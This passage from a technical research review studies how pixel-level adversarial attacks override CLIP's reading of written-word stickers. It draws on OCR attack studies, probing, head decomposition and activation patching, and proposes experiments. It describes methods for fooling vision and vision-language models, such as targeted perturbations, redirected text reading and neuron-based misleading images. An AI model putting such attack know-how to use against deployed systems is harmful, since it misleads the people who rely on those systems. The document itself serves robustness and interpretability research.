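Fort concluded that the model's reading of the sticker was less brittle than its response to the rest of the image, but he added that the sticker's small area might be the reason. Area alone could easily produce this pattern, even if the written word were no more robust than the rest of the image. In the earlier invented example of a frog with a FROG sticker, confining the attack to a tenth of the picture raised the required budget from 0.51 to about 5 grey levels, while leaving out a tenth would raise it only to 0.57.

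A proposed control confines the attack to a region of the same size and shape as the sticker but elsewhere in the image, once over the object and once over plain background. If these attacks fail as often as the one inside the sticker, the region's area is enough to explain the failures. One can also divide the achievable change in the margin by the number of pixels in each region, counting only changes that keep colour values between 0 and 1.

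### Moving a perturbed sticker to another picture

Fort also took a DEER sticker whose pixels he had altered to push CLIP towards "automobile" and pasted it onto unaltered photographs. In the examples he shows, "deer" and "automobile" each became slightly more probable, but CLIP still chose the class shown in the photograph. He concluded that the perturbation depended on the picture he had computed it for, and that the text was "equally easy to disrupt".

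That second conclusion seems to conflict with his earlier one that reading was not very brittle. Both could be true if damage to the word survives the move better than evidence for the target does. CLIP typically chooses the word written on a clean sticker, but it no longer did so with this one, which would again point to partial blocking.

The examples don't establish this because Fort doesn't show the same photographs with an unaltered DEER sticker, which might also have failed to make the model choose "deer". His TRUCK sticker shifted only part of the probability from cat to truck. If the altered sticker came from the attack on the whole image, it carried only part of a perturbation that had worked as a whole, so its weak push towards "automobile" would be unsurprising. A repeat of the test should paste three versions of each sticker onto several hundred photographs: unaltered, altered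 by the attack, and altered by random changes of equal size. The difference in the "deer" score between the unaltered and attacked versions would measure how much the attack damaged the word.

### Pixel attacks on text recognition

Blocking and redirection are possible only if a small perturbation can interfere with reading. Studies of optical character recognition (OCR), which converts images of text into text, show that small perturbations can do this.

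Song and Shmatikov (2018) attacked Tesseract, a widely used open-source OCR program, in *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images*. They chose 120 pairs of antonyms with similar spellings, such as "hire" and "fire", printed the words in 16 fonts, and altered the images so that Tesseract would output the antonym. This worked for at least 90% of the words in 14 of the fonts, and the lowest rate was 79%. Altering an image can therefore make a program read a chosen word instead of the printed one, at least when the two words look alike.

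Tesseract reads a line of text with a recurrent network, so its internals are unlike CLIP's. Beerens and Higham (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Transformer-based Optical Character Recognition to Adversarial Attacks*, studied TrOCR, which is closer to CLIP because its image encoder is a vision transformer. They measured the character error rate on handwritten lines, which is the number of edits needed to correct the output divided by the length of the correct text. Changes too small to notice pushed this rate above 1, so correcting the output took more edits than the text had characters. Making TrOCR produce a chosen error was harder. When they tried to replace one token (a word or part of a word) with the model's tenth most likely alternative, the best of three methods succeeded on 25.7% of images and the other two on about 8.5%.

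On this evidence, disrupting a model's reading is much easier than making it read chosen text. Attacks without access to gradients seem to follow the same pattern. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR using only the text it returned. They saw severe failures on some demonstration pages, including endless repetition and missing text, but could not make the model write text of their choosing. Even their untargeted attack fell short of near-total corruption on all nine pages of a formal pilot. Such attacks are weak, so their limited success doesn't show that the model would withstand a gradient-based attack.

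OCR studies also offer parallels to Fort's sticker tests. Song and Shmatikov explain that a perturbation that turns "include" into "exclude" may not turn "internally" into "externally", because the recognition network's internal features depend on the surrounding letters. Pasting separately altered letters into a line of text didn't work against Tesseract either. A perturbed sticker could lose its effect on a new picture for a similar reason. *FAWA* (2020) reports that changing one recognised character requires perturbing its context as well as the character itself. If CLIP also uses context, a whole-image attack would disturb reading more easily than tests confined to the sticker suggest.

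The attack outside the sticker has a parallel in document-reading models. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) attacked Pix2Struct and Donut, two models that answer questions about scanned documents without a separate OCR step. The attacker can confine the changes to a stamp or a logo. In one illustration, altering a small patch in the top-right corner of an invoice produces a wrong answer. They also tried to spoil the answers to several questions at once, hoping that the same perturbation would spoil the answers to other questions about the document, but it generally did not. The models could probably still read much of the altered document, so a wrong answer about a text is weak evidence that the model can no longer read it.

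None of this shows that Fort's attack works through reading. The OCR attacks target the text output directly, and unlike OCR systems, CLIP can also produce a wrong answer by recognising an object instead. Redirection might also be easier in CLIP, because the reading heads' output would only have to move towards what a DOG sticker normally produces, without transmitting the letters D-O-G in order.

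The antonym experiment suggests a behavioural test for redirection, though this is a proposal. A researcher would put a HOUSE sticker on a photograph and find the smallest perturbation budget that makes CLIP choose "horse", then the smallest that makes it choose "cow". Repeating both attacks with a blank sticker would control for the photograph's own resemblance to either animal. If the HOUSE sticker consistently lowers the budget for "horse" relative to "cow", and the same holds for other words with similar spellings, the attack is probably exploiting the way CLIP reads letters. A negative result would not rule out redirection at the level of meaning, which would not produce this spelling effect.

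### Applying word probes to attacked pictures

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to examine what each layer of a network makes available, and found that classes become steadily easier to separate with depth. Hufe and colleagues used word probes to show at which layers a written word appears in CLIP's class token for unattacked pictures. The proposed test applies such probes to attacked pictures.

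Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, ran this test on objects. They adapted a 152-layer ResNet to CIFAR-10, trained probes at its intermediate layers, and then attacked the network's final classification with a budget of 8/255. Most of the probes still predicted the correct class nearly as often as before. The probability of the target class rose only in the last layers, so if an attack made the network classify a car as a tortoise, probes at the middle layers would usually still classify it as a car.

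If CLIP behaves similarly, much of its processing may continue normally while the attack changes the answer near the end. The result doesn't transfer directly, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan used no written words and their probes used each layer's whole activation instead of a class token. In CLIP, the word reaches the class token mostly in the second half of the encoder, so the model may read the word in the same layers where the attack takes effect.

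CLIP's own score for "truck" can fall after the attack even when the model still reads the word. Suppose the text embeddings of "dog" and "truck" have a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the perturbation adds 0.275 times the difference between them ("dog" minus "truck") to the image embedding. Ignoring a slight change in length, the image's cosine similarity with "dog" rises from 0.22 to 0.275, and its similarity with "truck" falls from 0.29 to 0.235. The margin of "dog" over "truck" goes from −0.07 to +0.04, and half of that change comes from the fall in the "truck" score, although the perturbation hasn't interfered with reading. A probe for written words can avoid this problem because it doesn't have to use the text embeddings' directions.

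The training pictures should combine objects and words independently, so that the probe can't infer the word from the object. The words must include the target class's name, or the probe could never detect redirection. Stickers should vary in position and typeface, and some should be blank. At each layer, the experimenter trains two probes on the class token, one for the word and one for the object, using only unattacked pictures. Another word probe, trained on the vectors at the sticker's patches, would help show where the word is lost. If the word remains at those patches but never appears in the class token, something has blocked its transfer from one to the other.

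The experimenter then fixes the probes and applies them to new pictures under five conditions:

| Change to the stickered picture | Purpose |
|---|---|
| None | Gives the probes' normal accuracy |
| Random changes of +ε or −ε to every colour value | Shows how much accuracy falls from the size of the change alone |
| Attack on the whole picture | Tests the effect to be explained |
| Attack outside the sticker only | Tests reading while the letters stay intact |
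| Attack on the same picture with a blank sticker | Shows what the word probe does when there is no word |

In the fourth condition, the sticker's edges should line up with the edges of CLIP's patches, so that no patch contains both altered and unaltered pixels. The sticker patches then enter the first layer exactly as before, and any later change in them must have come from the rest of the picture through attention.

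*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) suggests a practical scale. It compares 10,000 pairs of original and successfully attacked images on a ViT-B/32 CLIP model, with perturbations limited to 0.02 (about 5/255), and also runs random noise through the model.

For each layer, the results should give the share of pictures on which the word probe outputs the written word, the target word or something else. If the probe kept outputting TRUCK up to the last layer while CLIP classified the picture as "dog", that would strongly support outweighing, especially if the attack had not changed the sticker. If the probe switched to DOG, redirection would be the natural interpretation, unless the probe also output DOG when the sticker was blank, which would mean it was responding to general evidence for dogs. The "learn to spell" projection of Materzyńska and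 colleagues could provide a second check at the final embedding, because they trained it to respond to written words and not to pictured objects.

### When a probe fails

If a probe no longer detects TRUCK under attack, the word may be missing, or it may be present in a form the probe wasn't trained on. Krakover and colleagues show that stronger perturbations move CLIP's image embeddings further from their original positions. They also cite earlier findings that the embeddings grow longer as noise increases. A probe trained on ordinary pictures may not work on these shifted embeddings.

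A constant shift is enough to cause trouble. The probe's score for word k is $w_k\cdot h + b_k$, where h is the class token's vector. If the attack adds roughly the same vector s to every picture, then

$$w_k\cdot(h+s) + b_k = (w_k\cdot h + b_k) + w_k\cdot s$$

Each word's score changes by its own fixed amount, regardless of the word on the sticker, so the probe may output the same word for every picture even though the vectors for TRUCK and SHIP stickers are as far apart as before. Refitting only the constants $b_k$ on attacked pictures would fix this failure. Retraining the entire probe could fix more complicated failures.

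Retraining introduces a different risk, which is that the probe could learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the word. While CLIP still favours the written word, the attack follows a gradient that points away from that word's text embedding, so perturbations computed against TRUCK will differ from those computed against SHIP. To check for this, the experimenter can apply each perturbation to the same picture with a blank sticker. If the probe still outputs TRUCK, that output can't come from the written word.

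Even a valid success after retraining would not show that CLIP itself can still read the word, because the retraining does not change CLIP's later layers. If the attack has rewritten the information in an unfamiliar form, those layers may be unable to use it even though it is still there.

Attacking the word probe directly would help to interpret its failures. Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probes at individual layers and drove accuracy to zero at the targeted layer, while distant layers were much less affected. In CLIP, the experimenter could choose a perturbation that makes the word probe fail, without targeting any class. If the word no longer affects CLIP's prediction, the prediction should return to the depicted class. If the prediction is still "truck", the perturbation has made the probe fail without stopping CLIP from using the word, and the same could be true when the probe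 fails under an ordinary attack.

### Information that is present but not decisive

Even a successful probe doesn't show that CLIP uses the word. On Hufe and colleagues' unattacked pictures, probes nearly always detected the misleading word at the last layer, but the models classified the pictures by the depicted object about half the time.

Larger vision-language models, which generate text about an image, raise the same issue. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026) examines five of them to find the depth at which text read from an image becomes causally usable, meaning that an intervention there changes the output. That depth varies with how the model combines vision and language. In CLIP, too, the layer where a probe first recovers the word may differ from the layer where the word starts to affect the classification. Showing that the model uses the word requires an intervention such as activation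 patching, which copies internal activations from one run into another.

Generating images from an embedding is another way to find information that survives in it without deciding the label. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) built unCLIP, an image generator whose decoder generates new pictures from a CLIP image embedding. They gave it the embedding of a picture of an apple with an "iPod" label. CLIP had assigned that picture 99.98% to "iPod" and 0.02% to "Granny Smith", with "pizza" as the only other option. The decoder still generated apples with high probability, and it never generated an iPod.

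This is less surprising than the probabilities make it seem, because with a scale factor of 100, odds of 99.98 to 0.02 require a difference of only 0.085 between the two cosines. The word had outweighed the apple, but the embedding still represented both. In Fort's attack, the written word could likewise have a near-zero probability while the embedding still represents it.

The unCLIP example involved no pixel attack, so the parallel needs its own experiment. One could decode the embeddings of stickered pictures before and after an attack, along with those of attacked pictures whose stickers are blank, and ask people who don't know which is which whether they see writing and what it says. If they could still read TRUCK, or part of it, after the attack, that would be evidence against complete blocking. Failure to read it would be harder to interpret, because the decoder learned from ordinary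 embeddings and may draw illegible letters even when the embedding contains the word.

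## Dividing the final score among heads, layers and image patches

The margin between two classes is a sum of contributions from the attention heads and MLPs in CLIP's image encoder. Adding up the reading heads' contributions separately from the rest can help distinguish the three explanations, though it can also mislead. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) published the method in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* and tested it on ordinary pictures. No one appears to have published results for pixel-attacked pictures, so using the method on attacked stickers is still a proposal.

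### Splitting the embedding into parts

CLIP multiplies the class token's normalised final vector by a matrix P, which maps it into the space that images and texts share. The final vector is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so one can map the contribution of each head and MLP separately. Write E for the image embedding before CLIP rescales it to length one. Leaving out the normalisation for now,

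$$E = P z_0 + \sum_{\ell,h,i} c_{\ell,h,i} + \sum_{\ell} P\,\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$$

where $z_0$ is the class token's starting vector, $\mathrm{MLP}_\ell$ is what the MLP in layer ℓ adds to the class token, and $c_{\ell,h,i}$ is what head h of layer ℓ contributes from position i:

$$c_{\ell,h,i} = a_{\ell,h,i}\; P\,W_{\ell,h}\,z_{\ell-1,i}$$

Here $a_{\ell,h,i}$ is the class token's attention to position i, $z_{\ell-1,i}$ is the head's input vector at that position, and the matrix $W_{\ell,h}$ determines what the head copies from it. Adding the terms over all positions gives the contribution of one head, and adding them over all heads and layers gives the contribution of one patch.

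Each term is a vector in the same space as the text embeddings, so its contribution to the margin is

$$m_{\ell,h,i} = \frac{100}{\lVert E\rVert}\; c_{\ell,h,i}\cdot(T_{\text{target}}-T_{\text{written}})$$

These contributions, together with those of the MLPs and the starting vector, add up exactly to the margin. A Base-size encoder with 49 patches has 7,200 attention terms (12 layers × 12 heads per layer × 50 positions). The text embeddings enter only in the last step, so the same terms also give the margin between the target and the depicted class.

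The final normalisation subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned vector γ and adds another, β. Gandelsman and colleagues record the mean and σ while the model processes the picture and then treat them as constants. They fold γ/σ into P and divide the remaining constant equally among the attention terms. This keeps the total exact, but each head gets a share of the constant regardless of what it did. One can instead subtract each contribution's own mean from it, which is also exact because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. This leaves only β, which is the same for every picture. σ can't be split up this way.

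The method suits vision transformers better than CLIP's ResNets, which apply a nonlinear function after each addition. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) therefore splits the output among pairs, each pairing a late neuron with a head of the final attention layer. Keeping 20% of these contributions and replacing the rest with their averages lowered classification accuracy by only about 5%.

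### The last four attention layers

Gandelsman and colleagues measured each part's importance by mean-ablation, which replaces the part's contribution with its average over many pictures, so that it no longer helps to distinguish one picture from another. Replacing the contributions of all the MLPs lowered ImageNet accuracy from 70.2% to 67.0% in ViT-B/16, from 75.3% to 74.1% in ViT-L/14 and from 78.0% to 76.3% in ViT-H/14. Replacing the contributions of all the attention layers except the last four also made little difference, but accuracy dropped sharply when they replaced those of the last four too.

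For ordinary pictures, nearly everything that directly separates the classes comes from four attention layers, which contain 64 heads in ViT-L. The earlier layers also matter, because these heads copy vectors that the earlier layers computed. The ablation did not measure that indirect contribution, since it changed only the final sum and not the inputs to later layers.

### Labelling heads with descriptions

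To find out what each late head contributes, the same researchers wrote an algorithm called TextSpan. It starts with a head's contributions $c_1,\dots,c_K$ on K pictures and the text embeddings $R_j$ of 3,498 image descriptions, most of them general, that ChatGPT generated. In each round it picks the description along which the head's output varies most from picture to picture:

$$j^* = \arg\max_j\; \mathrm{Var}_k\,(c_k\cdot R_j)$$

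It then removes that direction from the head's outputs and from the remaining descriptions, so the next description it picks has to capture something new. The researchers chose 60 descriptions for each late head of ViT-L, then replaced each head's output with the part its descriptions captured and everything else with averages. Accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model.

Some heads specialise in one kind of content. In ViT-L, with layers numbered from 0 to 23, head 11 of layer 22 responds to colours, head 10 of layer 23 to the number of objects, and head 11 of layer 21 to places. The top five descriptions for head 8 of layer 22 are all about letters, starting with "A photo with the letter V". At least three other heads in late layers have a letter among their top five descriptions, alongside unrelated subjects such as dogs, bridges and mosaics.

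A head labelled "letters" may not be able to tell TRUCK from SHIP. The label also depends on the list of descriptions, and the researchers added more letters to that list after noticing the pattern. A TextSpan study of stickers should include a description such as "a photo with the word truck on it" for every class name. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) labels heads from their weights alone. That could be useful here because a perturbation changes a head's attention and inputs but not its weights.

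The labels were accurate enough to correct one kind of mistake. The Waterbirds dataset pastes birds onto backgrounds of land or water, and CLIP tends to misclassify waterbirds on land. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the heads labelled as responding to locations, ViT-L's accuracy on the worst-affected group of pictures rose from 47.7% to 72.9%. Ablating the best of five random sets of ten heads raised it to 57.7%. In ViT-H, ablating the location heads raised accuracy on that group only from 37.2% to 43.3%.

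### The margin before and after an attack

Suppose that a picture shows a ship with a TRUCK sticker and that the attacker wants CLIP to classify it as a dog. Before the attack, "dog" trails "truck" by 7 points. The reading heads account for 6 of them and everything else for 1, because a ship looks slightly more like a truck than like a dog. These figures are invented, as are those in the table:

| Case | Reading heads | Everything else | Margin |
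|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | −6 | −1 | −7 |
| Reading outweighed | −6 | +10 | +4 |
| Reading redirected | +5 | −1 | +4 |
| Reading only blocked | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| A mixture | −3 | +7 | +4 |

Blocking alone leaves "truck" 1 point ahead of "dog". In the earlier cat example, it made the margin positive because a cat already looks more like a dog than a truck. Tests for blocking therefore work better with pictures in which everything else favours the written class.

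The mixture is probably the most realistic case. The margin rises by 11 points, and the reading heads supply 3 of them, or 27%. That share would be 0% if the attack only outweighed the word and 100% if it only redirected the reading heads. But the share doesn't distinguish blocking from redirection. The heads' contribution to the margin rises from −6 to −3, which could mean that they add less to the "truck" score or that they have started to add to the "dog" score. Calculating their contributions to the two scores separately would help to distinguish these cases.

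The zero in the table also needs a baseline, since reading heads will rarely contribute exactly zero when there is no word. The experimenter should measure the same heads with a blank sticker, with and without the perturbation. In each condition, subtracting the heads' contribution for the blank picture from their contribution for the TRUCK picture estimates how much the word contributes. The experimenter should also list the heads individually, because a total of −6 could be the sum of −8 from one head and +2 from another.

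The size of a head's output adds information that the margin leaves out. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* uses the length of the vector that a head adds to the class token,

$$\varphi_h(x) = \Big\lVert \sum_i a_{h,i}\,W_h z_i \Big\rVert$$

and compares it with the head's mean and standard deviation on pictures without text. If a reading head's output falls back to its usual length for such pictures, the head has probably stopped responding to the sticker. If the output stays long but no longer favours "truck", the head is transmitting something else, which may or may not be "dog".

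*Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used this approach on language models. For adversarial inputs, it projected the output of every attention head onto the difference between the correct and incorrect answers. In a letter-prediction task, one head accounted for much more of the error than the others, consistently favouring Q on inputs where the answer was A.

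### Splitting the margin by patch

Adding up the contributions by patch produces a heatmap that indicates which parts of the picture raise the score for a given description. Gandelsman and colleagues used these heatmaps to separate objects from their backgrounds in ImageNet pictures and classified 75.2% of pixels correctly, compared with 70.3% for the best other method they tested. They also subtracted one description's heatmap from another's. Doing this with the captions for "dog" and "truck" would give a map of the margin.

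On an attacked picture, this map could show how redirection happens. If the reading heads' contribution of +5 comes from the sticker's patches, the perturbation has probably changed how the heads read the letters. If it comes from the sky or the water, the heads are picking up "dog" from patches that contain no writing. If the attack works by outweighing instead, the sticker's patches should still favour "truck" while other patches favour "dog".

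However, a patch's contribution may not come from its own pixels, because earlier heads copy information between patches. The segmentation results suggest that this mixing is limited in ordinary photographs, but a perturbation might increase it.

### Neurons behind the late heads

If most of the change falls under "everything else", the next step is to find out what fed those heads. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024), in *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, traced the effects of single MLP neurons. A neuron adds hardly anything to the final sum directly, but later heads copy what it writes at each position. For neuron n in layer ℓ, they define the second-order effect as

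$$\phi_n = \sum_{\ell'>\ell}\,\sum_{h,i} p_{n,i}\;a_{\ell',h,i}\;P\,W_{\ell',h}\,w_n$$

where $p_{n,i}$ is the neuron's activation at position i and $w_n$ is the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream there, scaled by the activation.

In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, these effects were strongest for neurons in layers 8 to 10 (counting from 0), just before or among the layers whose heads have the largest direct effects. Each neuron had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. The effect pointed in roughly the same direction each time, so the researchers could describe it with a short list of words. Many neurons had several unrelated meanings, such as one that pushed the embedding towards both "yacht" and "cabriolet".

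The researchers used these double meanings to produce misleading images. For a pair of classes, they took the difference between the two text embeddings, the direction that determines the margin, and chose the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that aligned with it best. They had a language model write scene descriptions that included the correct object and some of the words associated with those neurons, and an image generator turned the descriptions into pictures. For the pair dog and deer, 22.7 out of 100 pictures fooled CLIP on average, and for four other pairs the figure was between 5 and 8. With randomly chosen neurons, the figure was never above 1.3.

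These pictures differ from Fort's attack because they contain visible objects and aren't perturbations of an existing photograph. Their success rates are much lower than those of pixel attacks, although the researchers didn't optimise the images. The pictures still show that CLIP's internal overlaps between concepts can change a classification. A pixel attack might activate the same neurons without adding a visible object. One could test this by listing the neurons that favour "dog" over "truck" before the attack, then checking whether their second-order effects grow more than those of other neurons.

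### Where the perturbation grows

In *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers*, Islam, Chacko and colleagues (2025) measured how the difference between a picture and its perturbed version grows from layer to layer. They used a Base-size vision transformer trained on ImageNet, not a CLIP model, and perturbed 500 pictures so that each one's class token was close to that of a different target picture. At every layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between the class tokens of each original picture and its perturbed version.

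| Layers | Class token | Patches |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Very similar to the original | 80–100% of vectors have a similarity above 0.8 |
| 3–8 | Gradually moves away from the original | Differences grow, especially in the MLPs |
| 9–11 | Moves away sharply and towards the target | Large differences, especially in the attention output |

The late move towards the target matches what Fort and Lakshminarayanan found when they probed an attacked ResNet. High similarity in the first layers is weaker evidence than it seems, because the class token starts out the same for every picture and even unrelated pictures begin with similar vectors. Islam and colleagues plot the similarity between the original and target pictures for comparison. Cosine similarity can also make a change look smaller than it is. At a similarity of 0.99, two vectors of equal length differ by 14% of that length.

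Islam and colleagues then tested whether the early changes cause the late ones. They identified neurons that were important for perturbed pictures but not for the originals and reduced their activations. Doing this in the first layer alone restored most of the accuracy, while doing it only in the late layers hardly helped. With their full method, accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 71.6%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 88.0% to 85.7%. They conclude that the changes that matter begin early, before they are easy to see in the class token.

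Any disturbance in the first layer might also ruin a perturbation tuned precisely to the network. Strong random noise, for example, can restore much of CLIP's accuracy under attack. Reducing the activations of the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether the choice of neurons matters. A second check would be to let the attacker optimise the perturbation against the modified network.

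Research on CLIP also suggests that the early layers are important. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) studies CLIP models fine-tuned with TeCoA or FARE, two methods that make them more resistant to pixel attacks. In these models, the first attention block gives almost the same output for a natural photograph as for a plain white image, with similarities of 0.90 and 0.95, compared with 0.37 in standard CLIP. The resistant models may therefore stop perturbations at the first layer, but this doesn't show how an attack grows in the standard model. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* examines attacked standard CLIP at every layer, but it compares dictionary features instead of the size of the change.

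To apply Islam and colleagues' approach to stickers, one could measure the relative change at each layer,

$$g_\ell = \frac{\lVert z'_\ell - z_\ell\rVert}{\lVert z_\ell\rVert}$$

where $z_\ell$ and $z'_\ell$ are the vectors at one position before and after the attack. The experimenter would calculate it separately for the class token, the sticker's patches and the other patches, and repeat it with random noise of the same size. If the sticker's patches change no more under attack than under noise before the reading heads copy from them, the perturbation probably hasn't altered the word itself. It could still have changed where the heads attend.

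Adding up the margin contributions layer by layer for the original and attacked pictures would show the layer at which the attack starts to affect the score directly. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* extends the splitting method to other vision transformers by mapping their contributions into CLIP's space. This would allow the same comparison in networks like the one Islam and colleagues studied.

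### How the split can mislead

A direct contribution leaves out a head's effects through later layers. In the Base-size encoder that Hufe and colleagues studied, the head that attended most to text is in layer 6, and heads that early add little directly to the final sum. If this head helps CLIP read, it may do so by changing the class token so that later heads attend more to the sticker. A perturbation that disrupted this head would then appear in the table as a change in the later heads. The second-order method would also miss this effect, because it covers what later heads copy but not how a neuron changes where they attend.

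*From What to How* (2025) tested how much this matters in CLIP's ViT-L/14 by ranking components by estimated importance and removing them in that order. Multiplying each component's activation by its gradient gave the best ranking, because the gradient includes effects through later layers. Ranking by direct projection onto the text embedding did worse. An experimenter could calculate both scores for the reading heads and treat a large disagreement as a sign of indirect effects.

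Later layers may also erase what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found this in a four-layer language model and showed that it makes direct contributions misleading. In the ship example, suppose the reading heads still contribute −6 but a later layer cancels this with +6. The word would no longer affect the score, but the table would make it look as though other evidence had outweighed it. Replacing TRUCK with another word under the same perturbation could reveal this. A layer that erases the word would counteract the contribution of whichever word was on the sticker, while separate evidence for "dog" should stay about the same.

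Dividing by the embedding's length causes a different error. CLIP divides the summed vector by its length, so anything that lengthens the vector shrinks every contribution. If the perturbation adds a vector at right angles to the original sum and three-quarters as long, the total becomes 1.25 times as long. The reading heads' contribution then goes from −6 to −4.8 even if their output hasn't changed, as if the attack had blocked a fifth of the word's signal. Using the original picture's divisors for both pictures avoids this, but the contributions for the attacked picture then no longer add up to its actual margin.

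The same shared divisors make it hard to predict the effect of removing a head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that removing a head changes the final normalisation and therefore rescales every other contribution. In some cases, removing a head that had favoured the correct answer increased that answer's lead. Later layers can also compensate for a missing part. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the outputs of all the neurons in layer 9 of ViT-B/32 with averages and recomputed the later layers, accuracy was 52.3%. When they replaced only the neurons' second-order effects, without recomputing the later layers, accuracy was 29.6%.

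The split also describes each picture separately and doesn't show which changes caused the new classification. The reading heads' contribution might fall only as a side effect of the attack, and "dog" would have won without that drop. Testing this requires changing the heads' outputs and rerunning the rest of the model, for example by replacing their outputs on the attacked picture with their outputs on the original.

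## Swapping internal activations to establish cause

Activation patching, which copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another, can test whether a change in the reading heads caused the new classification. Researchers have used it on CLIP to study written words and on convolutional networks to study pixel attacks. No one appears to have used it on CLIP with pictures that contain both a written word and a pixel attack, so the main experiment below is a proposal.

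### How patching works

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains the method with a language model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum sentence, replaces one activation with its saved counterpart, and lets the later layers compute as usual. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", the activation carries information about the landmark. The swap doesn't test for grammar, because both sentences have the same grammar.

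Patching activations from an intact run into a disrupted one shows which are enough to restore a behaviour, and patching in the opposite direction shows which the behaviour needs. If an output requires two components, restoring only one does nothing, while disrupting either one breaks the output. If either component is enough on its own, restoring either one works, while disrupting just one has no effect. *HydraHead* (2026), a study of language models, treats a head as dispensable if disrupting it barely changes the correct answer's lead, but that inference fails when another head can do the same job.

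If the behaviour to explain is a pixel attack's override of a written word, copying activations from the attacked run into the unattacked run tests whether they are enough to make the model choose the target class. Restoring the original activations in the attacked run tests whether the override depends on the attack's changes to them.

### Related methods and their costs

Ablation replaces an activation with zeros or, in mean-ablation, with its average. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) prefers the word "intervention", since the model still receives a value. Mean-ablating a head that reads written words also removes any information it carries about the object, whereas swapping its output between a picture with a word sticker and the attacked version of that picture changes only the part of the output that the perturbation altered.

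Path patching lets the new activation affect only one chosen later component. It could show, for example, whether the layer-6 head that Hufe and colleagues found affects the embedding directly or through a head in layer 11.

Exhaustive patching is expensive. As *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out, every layer and position requires another forward pass. A Base-size encoder with 144 heads and 50 positions allows 7,200 single swaps per picture, or 7.2 million passes for 1,000 pictures. Attribution patching replaces these with an estimate from the gradient of the margin:

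$$\Delta m \approx (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{destination}})\cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Here $a$ is the activation and the gradient comes from the destination run. According to *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), two forward passes and one backward pass per picture are enough to estimate every swap. The same 1,000 pictures therefore need 3,000 passes.

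The estimate assumes that the margin responds linearly, which may not hold in a vision transformer. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) compared exact patching with gradient estimates for the connections between components. On a standard ViT-B, the simplest estimate did little better than removing connections at random. The best estimate needed about ten times as many connections as exact patching to reach similar accuracy. Attribution patching is therefore better for shortlisting than for drawing conclusions.

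### Published uses in vision models

Żukowska and colleagues also published the closest study of written words. They treated OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 as a network of connections between heads and MLPs, and used pairs of pictures with and without added text. They went through the connections one at a time, replacing what each one transmitted with its value from the picture without text. If the score changed little enough, they removed the connection from the circuit. They did this for 13 words that often misled the model.

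To test these circuits, they calculated the average difference that text made to each component's output and subtracted that direction at the circuit's connections. This cut the share of large-text pictures classified by their text from 39.1% to 2.8%. The drop is this large partly because they report results at the subtraction strength that cuts the attack's success by 90%. The accuracies are more informative, rising from 34.7% to 50.0% on pictures with large text and falling only from 57.0% to 55.8% on ordinary pictures. Intervening on equally large sets of other connections didn't have this effect.

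Subtracting the text direction worked even in early layers, which fits the idea that reading begins before the last few layers.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that the effect of swapping an activation can depend on the layer. In a vision transformer that counts objects, copying the vector for an additional object into the run for a one-object picture changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers. In later layers, the information the model used had presumably moved to other positions. One could look for the same transition in an attacked picture by restoring the original activations at the sticker's patches at successive layers. Restoring them should no longer help once information about the word has reached the class token.

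Restoring only the sticker's patches would be risky, though. In *Where To Look?*, Naren Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026) added noise to 100 pictures and restored single vectors inside CLIP's image encoder. They found almost no correlation (0.062) between a patch's effect and its overlap with the object the caption described. In one example, restoring a single patch recovered 0.718 of the lost similarity, although its overlap score was only 0.049.

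The score is misleading because it divides the area shared by the patch and the object's box by the total area they cover, so a small patch scores low even when it lies entirely inside a large box. In a picture with 49 patches, a patch inside a box covering 42% of the picture also scores 0.049. Some influential patches did not overlap the box, which is better evidence that useful information can be outside the object. The results also depended on how the picture was corrupted. In Qwen-2.5, a larger model, the most influential position recovered 0.54 on average after diffusion noise and 0.80 after blurring.

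The nearest precedent for pixel attacks is Coppola and Lee's (2024) *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*. They ran convolutional networks on clean pictures but replaced the activations of some first-layer channels with those from attacked pictures. In a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10, swapping the 3 most vulnerable of 16 channels lowered accuracy by 98% on pictures the network had classified correctly. Most other sets of three had little effect. In an EfficientNetV2 trained on larger photographs, 4 of 32 channels were enough to lower accuracy by more than 50%.

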